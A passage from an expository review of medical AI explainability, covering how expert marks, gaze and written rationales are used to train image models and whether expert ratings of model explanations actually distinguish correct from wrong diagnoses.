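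Running the order test on Kwon and colleagues' data would show how much of the difference comes from the task. If rationale-first models beat label-only models there, with the same training settings and accuracy measure as in the dementia forecast, the best explanation for the difference would be how direct the evidence is. If they did worse, the earlier gains would more likely reflect the older models or how the researchers measured accuracy.

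## Training image models on experts' marks, gaze and reasons

In the experiments so far, a rationale was either a passage from a patient's record or newly written sentences. Images give experts more ways to express a reason. For the CT scan of the woman with the lung mass, a radiologist could draw a box around the mass or trace its outline, and an eye tracker could record where the radiologist looked while reading the scan. The radiologist could also choose a named feature from a list, such as "spiculated margin" (fine spikes running from the mass into the lung), or dictate a sentence for the report: "Spiculated mass in the right upper lobe, suspicious for a primary tumour."

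### From marks to training signals

Boxes and outlines are the easiest to use because they already work as masks over the image. A developer can train the model to draw the marked region as a second task. Another option is to penalise the model when its heatmap, which colours the parts of the image that most influenced its output, extends beyond that region. Grad-CAM, a common type of heatmap, estimates this influence from gradients inside the network, whereas the penalty of Ross and colleagues uses gradients with respect to the input.

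Gaze takes little extra work to collect but is harder to interpret. Radiologists look at healthy areas while they search, and a long look may mean something is abnormal or just hard to make out. The SCI Institute's *Interpretable AI for Radiology* records eye movements during routine dictation, which links where a radiologist looked to the finding she was describing.

A model trained on named features can predict the features and then derive the diagnosis from them. This resembles rationale-first training, but the model chooses from a fixed list instead of composing text. A sentence from a report doesn't give the exact location of the evidence in the image, so the model has to learn which part of the image the sentence describes.

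### Hospitals, rulers and other shortcuts

Marking regions is mainly meant to stop a model from learning shortcuts, which are rules that work on the usual test images but fail in practice. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) lists hospital-specific markers, differences in image resolution and patients' demographics among the cues that models can use instead of the disease.

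In a well-known 2018 study, Zech and colleagues found that networks trained on chest X-rays could tell which hospital system an image came from. Pneumonia was much more common in one system's images than in the others', so recognising the source helped the networks diagnose it. *Counterfactual Analysis of Extent Leakage from Annotation-Derived Prompts* (2026) cites the study as documentation of the problem.

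An invented example shows how much such a clue can raise a model's score. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 X-rays from one hospital show pneumonia, but only 10 of 1,000 from another. A model that based its predictions only on the hospital would have a ROC-AUC of 0.78 on the combined images, but would do no better than chance within either hospital.

A radiologist's outline of the lungs should help stop a model from relying on a hospital's marker, which usually lies outside them. The outline can't remove a shortcut inside the lungs. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain into the chest, so a model could learn to recognise the drain and still satisfy a penalty for looking outside the lungs.

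### Eight readers and 80 X-rays

*GazeRIB* (Kittisut, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether gaze improves a model that grades lung disease on chest X-rays from normal to severe. Five radiologists and three residents had each read the same 80 X-rays up to nine times, with their eye movements recorded. For each reading, the researchers darkened a copy of the X-ray except for a circle around each point where the reader's gaze had rested. The circles had a radius of 87 to 200 pixels and faded towards the edge.

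The researchers trained seven types of network on these darkened copies, then froze all but the final layers of each and trained those on the original X-rays. The models therefore needed no gaze data to grade new patients. The main test used 2,897 other X-rays from the same health system, Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. The researchers also tested the models, without retraining, on two public collections, where they had to separate normal from abnormal images.

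| Gaze used in training | Emory: change in macro F1 (points) | SIIM-FISABIO-RSNA: ROC-AUC | MIMIC-Eye: ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.688 | 0.674 |
| One reader (average of eight) | +1.9 | 0.688 | 0.660 |
| Three residents | +5.9 | 0.707 | 0.670 |
| Five radiologists | +5.4 | 0.708 | 0.665 |
| Four radiologists and a resident | +5.3 | 0.712 | 0.669 |
| All eight readers | +7.5 | 0.730 | 0.682 |

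At Emory, gaze from a single reader made no clear difference, while gaze from every group of readers improved macro F1 by more than five points. One reader's darkened copies kept only about a fifth of the image, so adding readers may have helped partly by restoring evidence that a single reader had missed.

All four groups improved ROC-AUC on one outside collection, SIIM-FISABIO-RSNA, but none made a significant difference on the other, MIMIC-Eye, where single-reader gaze made the models slightly worse. The radiologist whose gaze helped most at Emory ranked last of the eight on both outside collections. A hospital that chose its best reader by testing on its own images could therefore choose one whose gaze helps less on images from elsewhere.

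The type of network also mattered. Training with all eight readers' gaze raised macro F1 at Emory by 7.8 to 14.8 points for the five convolutional networks, which process an image in small neighbourhoods of pixels. Of the two transformers, which split the image into patches and compare them with each other, one barely changed and the other got worse on every measure.

It is hard to tell how much of the gain came from gaze, because the models also differed in how they were trained. The comparison models started from networks trained on everyday photographs, and the researchers trained only the final layers on X-rays. For the gaze models, they first trained the whole network on X-rays, which could have helped even without eye-movement data. Kittisut and colleagues acknowledge this problem and also note that the number of darkened copies rose with the number of readers, from about 700 for one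 reader to 5,685 for eight. The number of copies can't be the whole explanation, because five radiologists supplied 68% more copies than three residents, yet the gain was slightly smaller.

Training the whole network on the 80 original X-rays, and separately on copies with random areas darkened, would settle most of this. Hiding random parts of an image is itself a common way to make networks less dependent on single details. The researchers measured the trained models' accuracy, but not whether the models relied on the areas where the readers had looked.

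### When the model needs the gaze too

*FixationFormer* (2026) gives the model the radiologist's eye movements along with the X-ray at the time of prediction, and reports results on three collections. On CXR-Gaze, gaze improved accuracy by about 1% or 2.5%, depending on how the model combined it with the image. On Reflacx, a harder collection, one version of the model improved significantly with gaze. On SIIM-ACR, gaze did not improve accuracy, and a model given only the eye movements learned nothing relevant from them.

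Even the gains are weak evidence that models learn to read X-rays from gaze. A radiologist who has spotted something abnormal tends to look back at it, so her eye movements partly reveal her conclusion. A model that receives those eye movements gets a hint from an expert who has already read the image, and in practice a hospital would have to pay for that reading.

CoGaze, the method in *Seeing Like Radiologists* (2026), needs gaze data only during training. Its reported improvements include 0.5% in outlining disease on a tuberculosis collection, 4.3% in ROC-AUC on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, and 35.8% in F1 on X-rays from Shenzhen that the model classified without training on their labels. CoGaze also uses clinical context, so gaze may account for only part of these gains.

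### Reasons for a tumour

Ma, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is There a Tumor?*, trained a model to find a tumour, justify the finding in clinical terms and point to the part of the image that supports each term. They assembled 180,000 sets, each with an image, a mask and a written rationale, and expert radiologists evaluated their quality. Ma and colleagues report that the model outlined and detected tumours better than existing models on several medical benchmarks. They also claim that it is more interpretable, but a justification can be convincing without reflecting how the model reached its finding.

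No one had to outline the evidence for each clinical term. The same group's earlier work on everyday photographs, by Li, Ma and Peng, shows how a language model can supply the rationales instead. GPT-4 wrote more than 4,000 for 1,000 kinds of object, such as the breast, beak and tail of an American robin. Four people, mostly graduate students, rated samples above 4.5 out of 5 on average for accuracy, completeness and how easy the features were to tell apart in an image.

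The researchers then fine-tuned CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text, under two constraints. Let $e_r$ be a numerical summary of the image patches that the model uses for reason $r$, and $t_y$ the model's summary of the name of the object:

$$D(e_r,e_{r'})\ge\epsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad D\Big(\sum_r e_r,\;t_y\Big)\le\delta$$

$D$ measures how different two summaries are, and $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ are limits that the researchers set. The first constraint requires the model to find different evidence for the beak and the tail. Under the second, all the evidence together has to indicate a robin, which stops the model from choosing irrelevant patches just to keep the reasons separate.

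The model was 2.0% to 10.1% more accurate than competing models, depending on the type of test, and located the evidence for its reasons 7.5% better. The method may suit images of tumours less well than images of robins, because a spiculated margin and an irregular shape are separate reasons that both appear along the same edge. A model that used the same patches for both would violate the first constraint.

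Li, Ma and Peng tested their heatmaps by comparing them with outlines of the objects. They took the close match as a sign of faithfulness, but it is better evidence of plausibility. If a model recognised a truck by the road beneath it, a faithful heatmap would highlight the road and match the truck's outline badly.

### A model trained on dermatologists' criteria

Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, trained a model on both named features and outlines, then tested it with clinicians. The model had to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from nevi, which are ordinary moles. Fourteen dermatologists annotated 3,611 magnified images of 1,981 lesions. For each image, they selected features from an agreed list, such as grey patterns or black dots at the edge, and outlined where each appeared. They knew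 the biopsy results, so these were label-conditioned rationales.

The model predicts which features are present and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two from the melanoma list. The training loss adds a term for the regions:

$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda_C\,\mathcal{L}_C+\lambda_A\,\mathcal{L}_A,\qquad \mathcal{L}_A = 1-\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{2\sum_p A_{cp}H_{cp}}{\sum_p A_{cp}+\sum_p H_{cp}}$$

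$\mathcal{L}_C$ is the ordinary loss for predicting the features, and $\mathcal{L}_A$ is the loss for one image with $C$ possible features. $A_{cp}$ is the value of the model's Grad-CAM heatmap for feature $c$ at pixel $p$, and $H_{cp}$ is the dermatologists' marking for the same feature and pixel. The fraction is the Dice score, which is 1 when heatmap and marking match exactly and 0 when they don't overlap. The researchers set $\lambda_C$ to 1 and $\lambda_A$ to 10.

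On 200 test lesions, half of them melanomas, the model's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on melanomas and on nevi) was 81%. A similar network trained only on diagnoses scored 80%. Each figure has a margin of error of about five points, so the gap is too small to count as a difference. The model trained on dermatologists' annotations did better in six of eight network designs.

The heatmaps changed much more. Their average intensity was 36 times higher inside the lesion than outside it, compared with 4 times for the label-only network. Their overlap with regions that other clinicians marked to explain their own diagnoses, measured by Dice score, rose from 0.39 to 0.48. At 0.48, two regions of equal size share just under half of their area. The improvement was partly expected, because training directly rewarded heatmaps that matched experts' outlines.

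Rulers and surgical skin marks can mislead a model for skin lesions, and they usually lie outside the lesion. Chanda and colleagues therefore take the shift in the heatmaps as evidence that their model relies less on such shortcuts. If they are right, its advantage over a network trained only on labels should hold at a clinic that uses rulers and marks differently. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), the follow-up, included such a test. On lesions from the same sources as its training images, the revised model scored 86.5% and the label-only network scored 83.6%. On images from a clinic left out of training, the revised model scored 76.9% and the label-only network scored 77.1%.

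Contrary to the argument about shortcuts, the model trained on explanations lost more at the new clinic (9.6 points versus 6.5), though the margins of error are too wide to rule out a modest benefit there. A different clinic may also have different cameras, lighting and patients, which change how the lesion itself looks. Teaching a model to ignore the surrounding skin doesn't correct for those changes.

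The revision also weakened the link between diagnosis and explanation. The 2024 model based its diagnosis on the features, so a clinician who saw the features knew the basis for the diagnosis. The new model predicts the diagnosis and the features through separate outputs, so it can diagnose melanoma regardless of which features it predicts. This separation let the researchers train the model on unannotated images.

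### What clinicians did with the explanations

In the 2024 study, 116 clinicians diagnosed images in three phases. Their average balanced accuracy was 66.2% without help, 72.3% with the model's diagnosis, and 73.2% with the diagnosis plus its explanation. The diagnosis helped, but adding the explanation made no significant difference (P = 0.34).

Confidence and trust did rise significantly. Chanda and colleagues report that adding explanations increased confidence by 12% and trust by 18%, but these are averages of percentage changes, which exaggerate the effect because a rise from 2 to 4 counts as +100% and a fall from 4 to 2 as only −50%. The average scores they report rose from about 7.5 to 7.8 for confidence and from about 6.7 to 7.0 for trust on a ten-point scale, or between 3% and 4% each.

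Clinicians also agreed with the model more often with explanations (79.5% of images) than without them (77.1%). When the model was wrong, agreement rose from 63.0% to 67.9%, though the increase could be due to chance. If the model was wrong on about a fifth of the images, as it was in its own test, agreement with its correct diagnoses rose by only about two points. There is therefore no sign that the explanations helped clinicians tell the model's correct diagnoses from its wrong ones.

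For melanomas, clinicians trusted the model slightly more when it cited the same features they did. For nevi there was no such pattern. One annotator, a dermatologist, had labelled most nevi "melanoma simulator", so the model often gave that as its reason. Many of the more than one hundred clinicians who saw the model's explanations disagreed with that reason.

In the follow-up, 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images each, first with the model's diagnosis alone and later with explanations too. Accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (P = 0.013), or about one extra correct image for every two dermatologists. Thirty-four improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The researchers suggest this study found a benefit because its model was more accurate and showed only its most confident explanation, and because participants had fewer other tasks.

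Neither study varied the order of the phases, so clinicians always saw the explanations last, after they had already seen the same images. Practice or a second look could account for some of the improvement. The explanations may also have led clinicians to defer to the model more often. Because the model was more accurate than the average clinician in both studies, this would raise their accuracy even if the explanations didn't help them spot errors.

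Eye tracking in the follow-up showed that, with explanations on the screen, dermatologists' eyes stopped at an average of 22.7 points when they disagreed with the model and 16.7 when they agreed. They looked more closely at diagnoses they doubted, which suggests that they might miss a wrong diagnosis they find convincing because they give it less scrutiny.

### Right place, wrong diagnosis

Across models, better localisation is only loosely associated with better accuracy. Both improved in Li, Ma and Peng's work on photographs. In dermatology, overlap with clinicians' regions rose clearly, but accuracy barely changed. The two can also move in opposite directions. Cohere Labs' *When AI Doctors "See" What Isn't There* describes models that answer questions about medical images. Fine-tuning them with rewards for correct answers raised their accuracy but made their answers depend less on what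 was in the image.

For a clinician, it matters more whether a single model's highlights are better when its diagnosis is right. Metzner and colleagues found this pattern in text, but the two dermatology studies don't report region overlap separately for correct and incorrect diagnoses. The 2024 study does include enough data for a rough estimate of how overlap in named features varied with agreement on the diagnosis. The average overlap between the model's features and a clinician's was 0.46 when both diagnosed melanoma, 0.23 when both diagnosed a nevus, and 0.27 over all 1,089 images, so it must have been close to zero for the 218 images where the model and clinician disagreed.

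This apparent warning mostly follows from how the list works, because people cite features of whichever diagnosis they made, melanoma or nevus. The overlap therefore reflects whether the model and clinician agree on the diagnosis, and clinicians working alone were right only about two thirds of the time.

Highlighted regions give even less warning of a wrong diagnosis, because melanomas and nevi occupy the same place in the image. A heatmap centred on the lesion fits either diagnosis. A dermatologist who finds a relevant feature in the highlighted area will assume that the model used it, although the heatmap shows only which area the model used. Chanda and colleagues call this the interpretability gap. The model may have used something else in the same area, or it may have misjudged the feature. *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* reports that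 GPT-4V sometimes misreads the features it describes.

A model can also make a correct prediction from the wrong evidence. In one of Li, Ma and Peng's examples, CLIP correctly reported a red traffic light but based this on a bunch of red balloons. *Beyond Classification* (2026) warns that transformers for medical images may likewise make a correct prediction that is only weakly tied to the lesion.

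Highlights should be more informative when the hard part is finding the abnormality rather than classifying it. If a model reports a lung nodule but highlights a rib, the radiologist can see the mistake. If it highlights a real nodule and calls it benign, the location doesn't help her check that judgement, and she needs to know which features led to it. Checking those features on real scans requires detailed annotations, which are scarce. *FunnyNodules* (Gallée, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces a synthetic dataset in which researchers control each image's attributes, so they can test whether a model's correct answers rest on the right attributes.

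## Expert ratings: do better explanations accompany correct diagnoses?

A written explanation contains more claims than a heatmap, so an expert has more chances to find one that is wrong. Researchers often ask experts to rate written explanations, and the average rating is often high. But the explanations can help a clinician decide which diagnoses to doubt only if experts find those for wrong diagnoses less convincing. An average over all the explanations doesn't measure that difference.

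### Measuring whether explanations track accuracy

Suppose that a model is right for a share $p$ of patients. Let $c_R$ be the share of its explanations that convince experts when the diagnosis is right, and $c_W$ the share that convince them when it is wrong. Explanations track accuracy to the extent that the difference between the two is above zero:

$$T = c_R - c_W$$

The chance that a diagnosis is correct, given a convincing explanation, is

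$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{convincing}) = \frac{p\,c_R}{p\,c_R + (1-p)\,c_W}$$

In an invented example, a model is 85% accurate, and a developer trains it to write better explanations without changing its accuracy.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing when the diagnosis is right | 90% | 95% |
| Convincing when the diagnosis is wrong | 50% | 90% |
| Difference ($T$) | 40 points | 5 points |
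| Chance of a correct diagnosis after a convincing explanation | 91% | 86% |
| Chance of a correct diagnosis after an unconvincing explanation | 53% | 74% |
| Wrong diagnoses with a convincing explanation, per 1,000 patients | 75 | 135 |

After training, experts find the explanations more convincing whether the diagnosis is right or wrong, and the overall share they find convincing rises from 84% to 94%. But a convincing explanation now barely raises the chance that a diagnosis is correct above the model's overall accuracy of 85%. A clinician who double-checks only the cases with unconvincing explanations would have caught 75 of the 150 errors before training and would catch 15 afterwards. For a diagnosis with a convincing explanation to be as likely to be correct as it was before, training would also have to raise the model's overall accuracy to about 91%.

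A study in which experts rate explanations only for correct diagnoses would find only the rise from 90% to 95%. The expert check of the dementia rationales had this limit because GPT-5.2 wrote all of them for known outcomes.

### Flawed reasons for correct answers

*Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* (2024) assessed GPT-4V's reasoning separately from its answers, which makes the study still useful even though the model is long out of date. GPT-4V answered 207 multiple-choice questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge quiz. The prompt asked it to describe the image, recall relevant medical knowledge, and then reason step by step. Nine physicians, one for each specialty, answered the questions in their own field and then marked each part of GPT-4V's response as correct, partially correct or incorrect.

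GPT-4V answered 81.6% of the questions correctly. The physicians scored 77.8% from memory and 95.2% when they could look things up. In 35.5% of GPT-4V's correct answers, at least one part of the explanation was flawed. The image description was the weakest part, with flaws in 27.2% of correct answers, compared with 12.4% for the step-by-step reasoning and 8.9% for the recalled knowledge. In one case, GPT-4V correctly diagnosed malignant syphilis but failed to recognise that two skin lesions, seen from different angles, came from the same disease. Some of the flaws were probably smaller, since the "partially correct" rating covered descriptions that missed minor details.

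Flaws in an explanation can warn of a wrong diagnosis only if they are more common in wrong answers than in correct ones. The published figures allow a rough estimate for flaws in recalled medical knowledge, which physicians found in 11.6% to 13.0% of answers. If this range covers the three difficulty levels, each with 69 questions, 25 or 26 answers were flawed in total. Fifteen of these were among the 169 correct answers, where a flaw would be a false alarm. That leaves 10 or 11 among the 38 wrong answers, a little over a quarter. Flawed knowledge was about three times as common in wrong answers as in correct ones, but most wrong answers still came with medical knowledge that the physician accepted.

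Physicians who answered more questions correctly also found more of these hidden flaws, with a rank correlation of 0.917. A correlation this high is unlikely to be chance, even with only nine physicians. The weaker physicians found fewer flaws even though all nine had the official answer and explanation in front of them. But each physician rated a different specialty, so differences between the images might explain the result. If differences between the physicians explain it, a clinician who consults a model because she is unsure about a case would be among the least likely to notice that its reasons are wrong, and explanations would protect her less than they would an expert.

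### Side by side with an expert's explanation

Yang, Yao and colleagues (2025) got a much more encouraging result with the same model in *Unveiling GPT-4V's hidden challenges behind high accuracy on USMLE questions*. The USMLE is the licensing exam for doctors in the United States. They used 150 practice questions with images from AMBOSS, a question bank for medical students, and GPT-4V answered 95 correctly. A doctor, a nurse and a medical student compared GPT-4V's explanation for each question with the expert explanation from AMBOSS, without knowing which was which or whether GPT-4V's answer was right.

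| GPT-4V's answer | Preferred the expert's explanation | No preference | Preferred GPT-4V's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right (95 questions) | 19 | 61 | 15 |
| Wrong (55 questions) | 47 | 8 | 0 |

If an explanation counts as convincing when raters liked it at least as much as the expert's, then 80% of GPT-4V's explanations were convincing when its answer was right, and 15% were when its answer was wrong. The chance that an answer was correct would rise from 63% to 90% given a convincing explanation and fall to 29% given an unconvincing one.

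The raters also judged that 79% of the explanations for right answers covered all the evidence for the answer, compared with 7% of those for wrong answers. Simpler features were much less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. For example, GPT-4V interpreted the image in 84% of its explanations for right answers and 93% of those for wrong ones.

The raters could compare GPT-4V's explanation with one from AMBOSS, which supported the correct answer. When GPT-4V was right, both explanations supported the same option, so raters could naturally have no preference. When it was wrong, the explanations supported different options, so the raters knew that one was mistaken and could compare the arguments point by point. The 65 points therefore partly measure how well people choose between two opposing explanations. A clinician with only the model's explanation has a harder task, and her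 figure would probably be lower.

A fairer test would show raters only the question and GPT-4V's explanation, record whether the explanation convinced them, and then reveal the correct answer. Neither study of GPT-4V did this.

### How the correct answer affects a rating

Knowing the correct diagnosis changes a rating in two ways. It can help the rater find real errors she would otherwise have missed. If the official explanation describes a fracture and the model's describes a normal bone, she doesn't have to notice the fracture herself. It may also make her judge identical reasoning more harshly when the answer was wrong. For example, she may call a long discussion of one diagnosis thorough if that diagnosis is right and fixated if it is wrong.

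Knowing the correct diagnosis can greatly change how closely raters' judgments of explanations track correctness. Suppose that raters who don't know the answer are convinced by 80% of explanations for right diagnoses and 70% for wrong ones, a difference of 10 points. If learning the answer makes them reject half of the explanations for wrong diagnoses that had convinced them, the 70% falls to 35% and the difference grows to 45 points, although the explanations are the same. A clinician at work would be in the same position as the raters who don't know the answer.

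The wording of a scoring guide can add to this. In the *New England Journal* study, the definition of "incorrect" reasoning included "leading to an incorrect conclusion". A physician who followed it literally would find it hard to rate reasoning as incorrect when the answer was right, however bad the reasoning was. When additional internists rated 34 of the cases, they agreed most with the original ratings on step-by-step reasoning and least on image description. Knowing the correct answer may have helped raters agree about the reasoning.

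Experts don't always find fault with explanations for wrong diagnoses. In Kwon and colleagues' Alzheimer's study, radiologists found no medical error in most of GPT-4's rationales for misdiagnosed cases. The type of mistake may explain why the exam questions gave a different result. On those questions, GPT-4V had misunderstood the image in 42 of its 55 wrong answers, and a reader can check an image description against the image. The descriptions in the Alzheimer's study may have been incomplete, so a rationale could match them fully and still reach the wrong diagnosis.

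### A reward for clinical reasoning

Lin, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-guided reinforcement learning method to improve psychiatric reasoning*, provide evidence on what happens to wrong answers when developers train a model to reason better. Their method, ClinMPO, uses reinforcement learning to train small Qwen3 models on multiple-choice psychiatry questions. Its reward comes from a rubric that five psychiatrists wrote. A response earns 2 points or none for each of five aspects of its content: how the disorder arises, the symptoms, the examination findings, the alternative diagnoses and the treatment. It gains or loses 1 point for clarity and 1 for organisation:

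$$R=\sum_{j=1}^{5}s_j+s_{\text{clarity}}+s_{\text{organisation}},\qquad s_j\in\{0,2\},\quad s_{\text{clarity}},s_{\text{organisation}}\in\{-1,1\}$$

Psychiatrists could not score every response during training, so a second language model, ClinRM, applied the rubric. It learned to do this from 18,569 question–answer pairs that Lin and colleagues generated with GPT-5 from psychiatry articles. Experts checked a tenth of the pairs and judged 83% of that sample acceptable.

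ClinRM receives the correct answer along with the response, which should help it find errors. But the formula has no term for whether the response's answer is correct. A response that identifies the symptoms and describes them clearly can still score well even if its answer is wrong.

For each training question, the model writes a group of responses, and what counts is how each one compares with the rest of its group. If $\mu$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma$ its standard deviation, the advantage of response $i$ is

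$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

Lin and colleagues gave content more points than style to give it more influence, but dividing by $\sigma$ can cancel this. If two of four clear, well-organised responses have perfect content and two get every aspect of it wrong, the rewards are 12, 12, 2 and 2. The average is 7 and the standard deviation is 5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. When the responses to a question are equally good or bad medically, style determines the whole update. For example, if four responses have equally good content but two are clear and two are wordy, with rewards of 8, 8, 6 and 6, the average is again 7 and the standard deviation is 1, so the advantages are the same as before.

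The trained models were somewhat more accurate than the untrained ones. The test had 1,737 difficult questions, each of which fewer than nine of 13 language models had answered correctly. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 28.3% before training, 32.4% after training with ClinMPO, and 31.0% after training with an ordinary reward for choosing the correct option. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 24.8%, 30.4% and 28.6%, respectively. Medical students averaged 30.9%. ClinMPO's gain over the untrained models was statistically significant, but its lead over the ordinary reward was only 23 questions for the larger model, and Lin and colleagues report no significance test for that comparison.

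### Clearer answers that were still wrong

Three clinicians rated the larger model's responses to 521 of the test questions, before and after training. They did not know which version had written each response, but they could see the correct answer. Lin and colleagues report the changes in average scores according to whether and how the model's answer changed.

| Answer before and after training | Content (0 to 10) | Clarity (−1 to 1) | Organisation (−1 to 1) |
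|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, then right | +2.18 | +0.85 | +0.99 |
| Wrong both times | +0.42 | +0.91 | +0.24 |
| Right, then wrong | −1.88 | +0.38 | +0.25 |

When the answer was wrong both before and after training, the clarity rating rose by almost half the width of its scale, slightly more than when training had corrected the answer. The content rating rose by only 4% of its scale. When training had turned a right answer into a wrong one, the clinicians rated the content worse but still rated the response clearer and better organised.

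These cases were common. The questions that the model answered correctly before and after training overlapped about as much as expected by chance. With accuracies of 28% before and 32% after, this means about half of the questions stayed wrong and almost a fifth went from right to wrong. From these shares, we can estimate that across all answers that were wrong after training, clarity rose by about 0.8 on average and content fell by about 0.2. So the wrong answers became much easier to read without becoming more medically accurate.

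Lin and colleagues consider it a good sign that responses improved even when the answer stayed wrong. They suggest that training may improve how a model constructs its answer before the improvement is large enough to change the final choice. This is possible, and a response that identifies the symptoms correctly could help a psychiatrist even if its conclusion is wrong. But the clinicians who rated these responses could see the correct answer. A psychiatrist who couldn't see it would notice the clearer writing immediately but would have to find the clinical error herself.

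The published changes in scores are not enough to calculate how closely explanation quality tracks correctness, which requires the scores themselves for right and wrong answers. They also leave out the questions that the model answered correctly both before and after training. Clarity improved greatly for wrong answers, which suggests that it is a poor sign of a correct answer. Content looks more promising because it rose most when training corrected an answer and fell when training made one wrong, but the clinicians may have relied on the correct answer to judge it.

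### Hesitation as a warning

The rubric takes off a point for repeated reconsideration, but seeing a model reconsider may be useful to readers. Lin and colleagues include an example about a therapist who feels hostile towards a client because she reminds him of the wife he is divorcing. The untrained model switched back and forth between two options, wrote that it was not fully sure, and chose the wrong one. The trained model went directly to the correct answer, which was to consult a colleague. The clinicians criticised the untrained model's response for hesitation and repetition, but the hesitation would have given a reader good reason to doubt its answer.

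Moëll, Sand Aronsson and Akbar (2025), in *Medical reasoning in LLMs*, also found that reasoning tended to be longer when the answer was wrong. They gave 100 medical exam questions to DeepSeek R1, a model that writes a long chain of thought, or reasoning text, before it answers, and it got 93 right. They suggest treating answers with under 5,000 characters of reasoning as more trustworthy, but this threshold needs testing on other questions because it is based on only seven wrong answers.

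In at least three of the seven cases that R1 got wrong, most of the claims in its explanation were still true. For a patient with a blocked leg artery, it correctly identified the problem, the likely cause and the urgency, but it chose surgery when the question asked for the next step, which was to start the blood thinner heparin. In another case, it recognised the skin disease porphyria cutanea tarda but preferred the alternative treatment to the usual one. In a third, it correctly named an enzyme but got one of its two properties wrong.

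Moëll and colleagues attribute the errors to faults such as fixating on one diagnosis and overthinking. But they focused on the seven wrong answers, which the clinician knew were wrong. The same faults may be common in the other 93 answers, in which case they would not indicate that a diagnosis is wrong.

If hesitation and length do signal errors, training a model to write concisely could remove the signal without removing the errors. One could check this with Lin and colleagues' responses by comparing how strongly length and expressions of doubt predict a wrong answer before and after training.

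### Physicians' satisfaction

Clinicians seldom fill in a rubric when they use a model, and their general impression may matter more than rubric scores. *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (*PLOS Digital Health*, March 2026) reports how satisfied physicians were with answers to 25 real clinical dilemmas. In the first stage, they consulted three systems: GPT-4o, the reasoning model o1, and OpenEvidence, which is designed for healthcare. In the second, they rated answers without knowing whether a language model or a person had written them. Across 100 answers, the median scores in the two stages were similar. Satisfaction did not correlate with the accuracy or relevance of the literature that an answer cited.

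This is evidence that physicians can be satisfied with badly sourced answers. It doesn't show how satisfaction relates to correct diagnosis, because the researchers did not evaluate clinical accuracy. In its press release, *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (2026), MedINT claims more broadly that satisfaction did not correlate with factual accuracy or clinical appropriateness. MedINT's clinical team took part in the study, and the company offers a platform where people validate such answers. The paper's abstract supports only the narrower claim about literature. An ordinary explanation for that finding is that busy physicians may not open the references, and they can't tell a bad citation from a good one until they do.

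In *Accuracy and Reliability of Chatbot Responses to Physician Questions* (2023), 33 physicians wrote 180 questions and scored a chatbot's answers for accuracy and completeness. The two scores had a modest correlation of 0.4, so more complete answers tended to be more accurate. The true link may be weaker, because the same physician usually gave both scores, and a good impression of one quality tends to raise the score for another.

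Ratings may work better for comparing models than for spotting a single model's errors. In *Do I Trust the AI?*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 37 physicians score and rank language models' and other physicians' analyses of nine clinical cases. The physicians saw models that did better on standard medical tests as more capable, but further gains in test performance brought smaller gains in perceived capability. A hospital could use such ratings to reject a weak model, but they would be less help in choosing between two strong ones and would not show which of the chosen model's diagnoses are wrong.

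### Rubrics and rater agreement

A rating is informative only if different experts would give roughly the same one. Researchers often measure this agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. If two raters each call 90% of explanations good, they would agree on 82% by chance alone, so an actual agreement of 90% gives a kappa of only (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

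In the *New England Journal* study, kappa was 0.47 for image description, 0.56 for recalled knowledge and 0.70 for step-by-step reasoning. Lin and colleagues' three clinicians agreed better, with coefficients ranging from 0.63 for whether a response had identified the symptoms correctly to 0.91 for organisation. Yang and colleagues report that the student's and the nurse's ratings matched the doctor's 95% and 86% of the time, respectively, without a correction for chance.

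Medical schools had the same difficulty long before language models. Jiang and colleagues review IDEA, a rubric that educators developed to score the reasoning in doctors' notes. Its reliability was between 0.53 and 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and a revised version reached 0.84. Both versions measure how well a doctor writes down her reasoning, and nobody has yet established how reliable they are for text from a language model.

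Splitting a judgement into yes-or-no questions usually makes raters more consistent, but a long checklist can give poor answers high scores. Jiang and colleagues cite an evaluation of expert-level writing in several fields, including medicine, in which the share of checklist items an answer covered was only weakly related to its accuracy. An answer can mention everything an expert would and still get much of it wrong. They also cite a test of five difficult clinical scenarios in which models met 80% to 90% of the simple, low-stakes criteria but only 32% to 42% of those essential for safety. If every item counts equally, a response could omit an urgent warning and still score highly.

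### Overlap scores and language models as judges

Because experts are expensive, many researchers score explanations automatically against a reference text. ROUGE-1 measures how many single words the two texts share, and ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. BERTScore compares numerical representations of the words, so synonyms can also raise the score.

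An invented reference for the woman with the lung mass shows the weakness of counting words:

- *Reference:* "TTF-1 is positive and GATA3 is negative, so this is a lung cancer."
- *Wrong explanation:* "TTF-1 is negative and GATA3 is positive, so this is a breast cancer."
- *Correct explanation:* "The stains point to a tumour that began in the lung, not the breast."

The wrong explanation shares 12 of its 13 words with the reference and scores 0.92 on ROUGE-1 and 0.77 on ROUGE-L. The correct explanation, a paraphrase, scores 0.15 on ROUGE-1. BERTScore should give the paraphrase a higher score than ROUGE does, but because it compares individual words, swapping "positive" and "negative" changes the score little.

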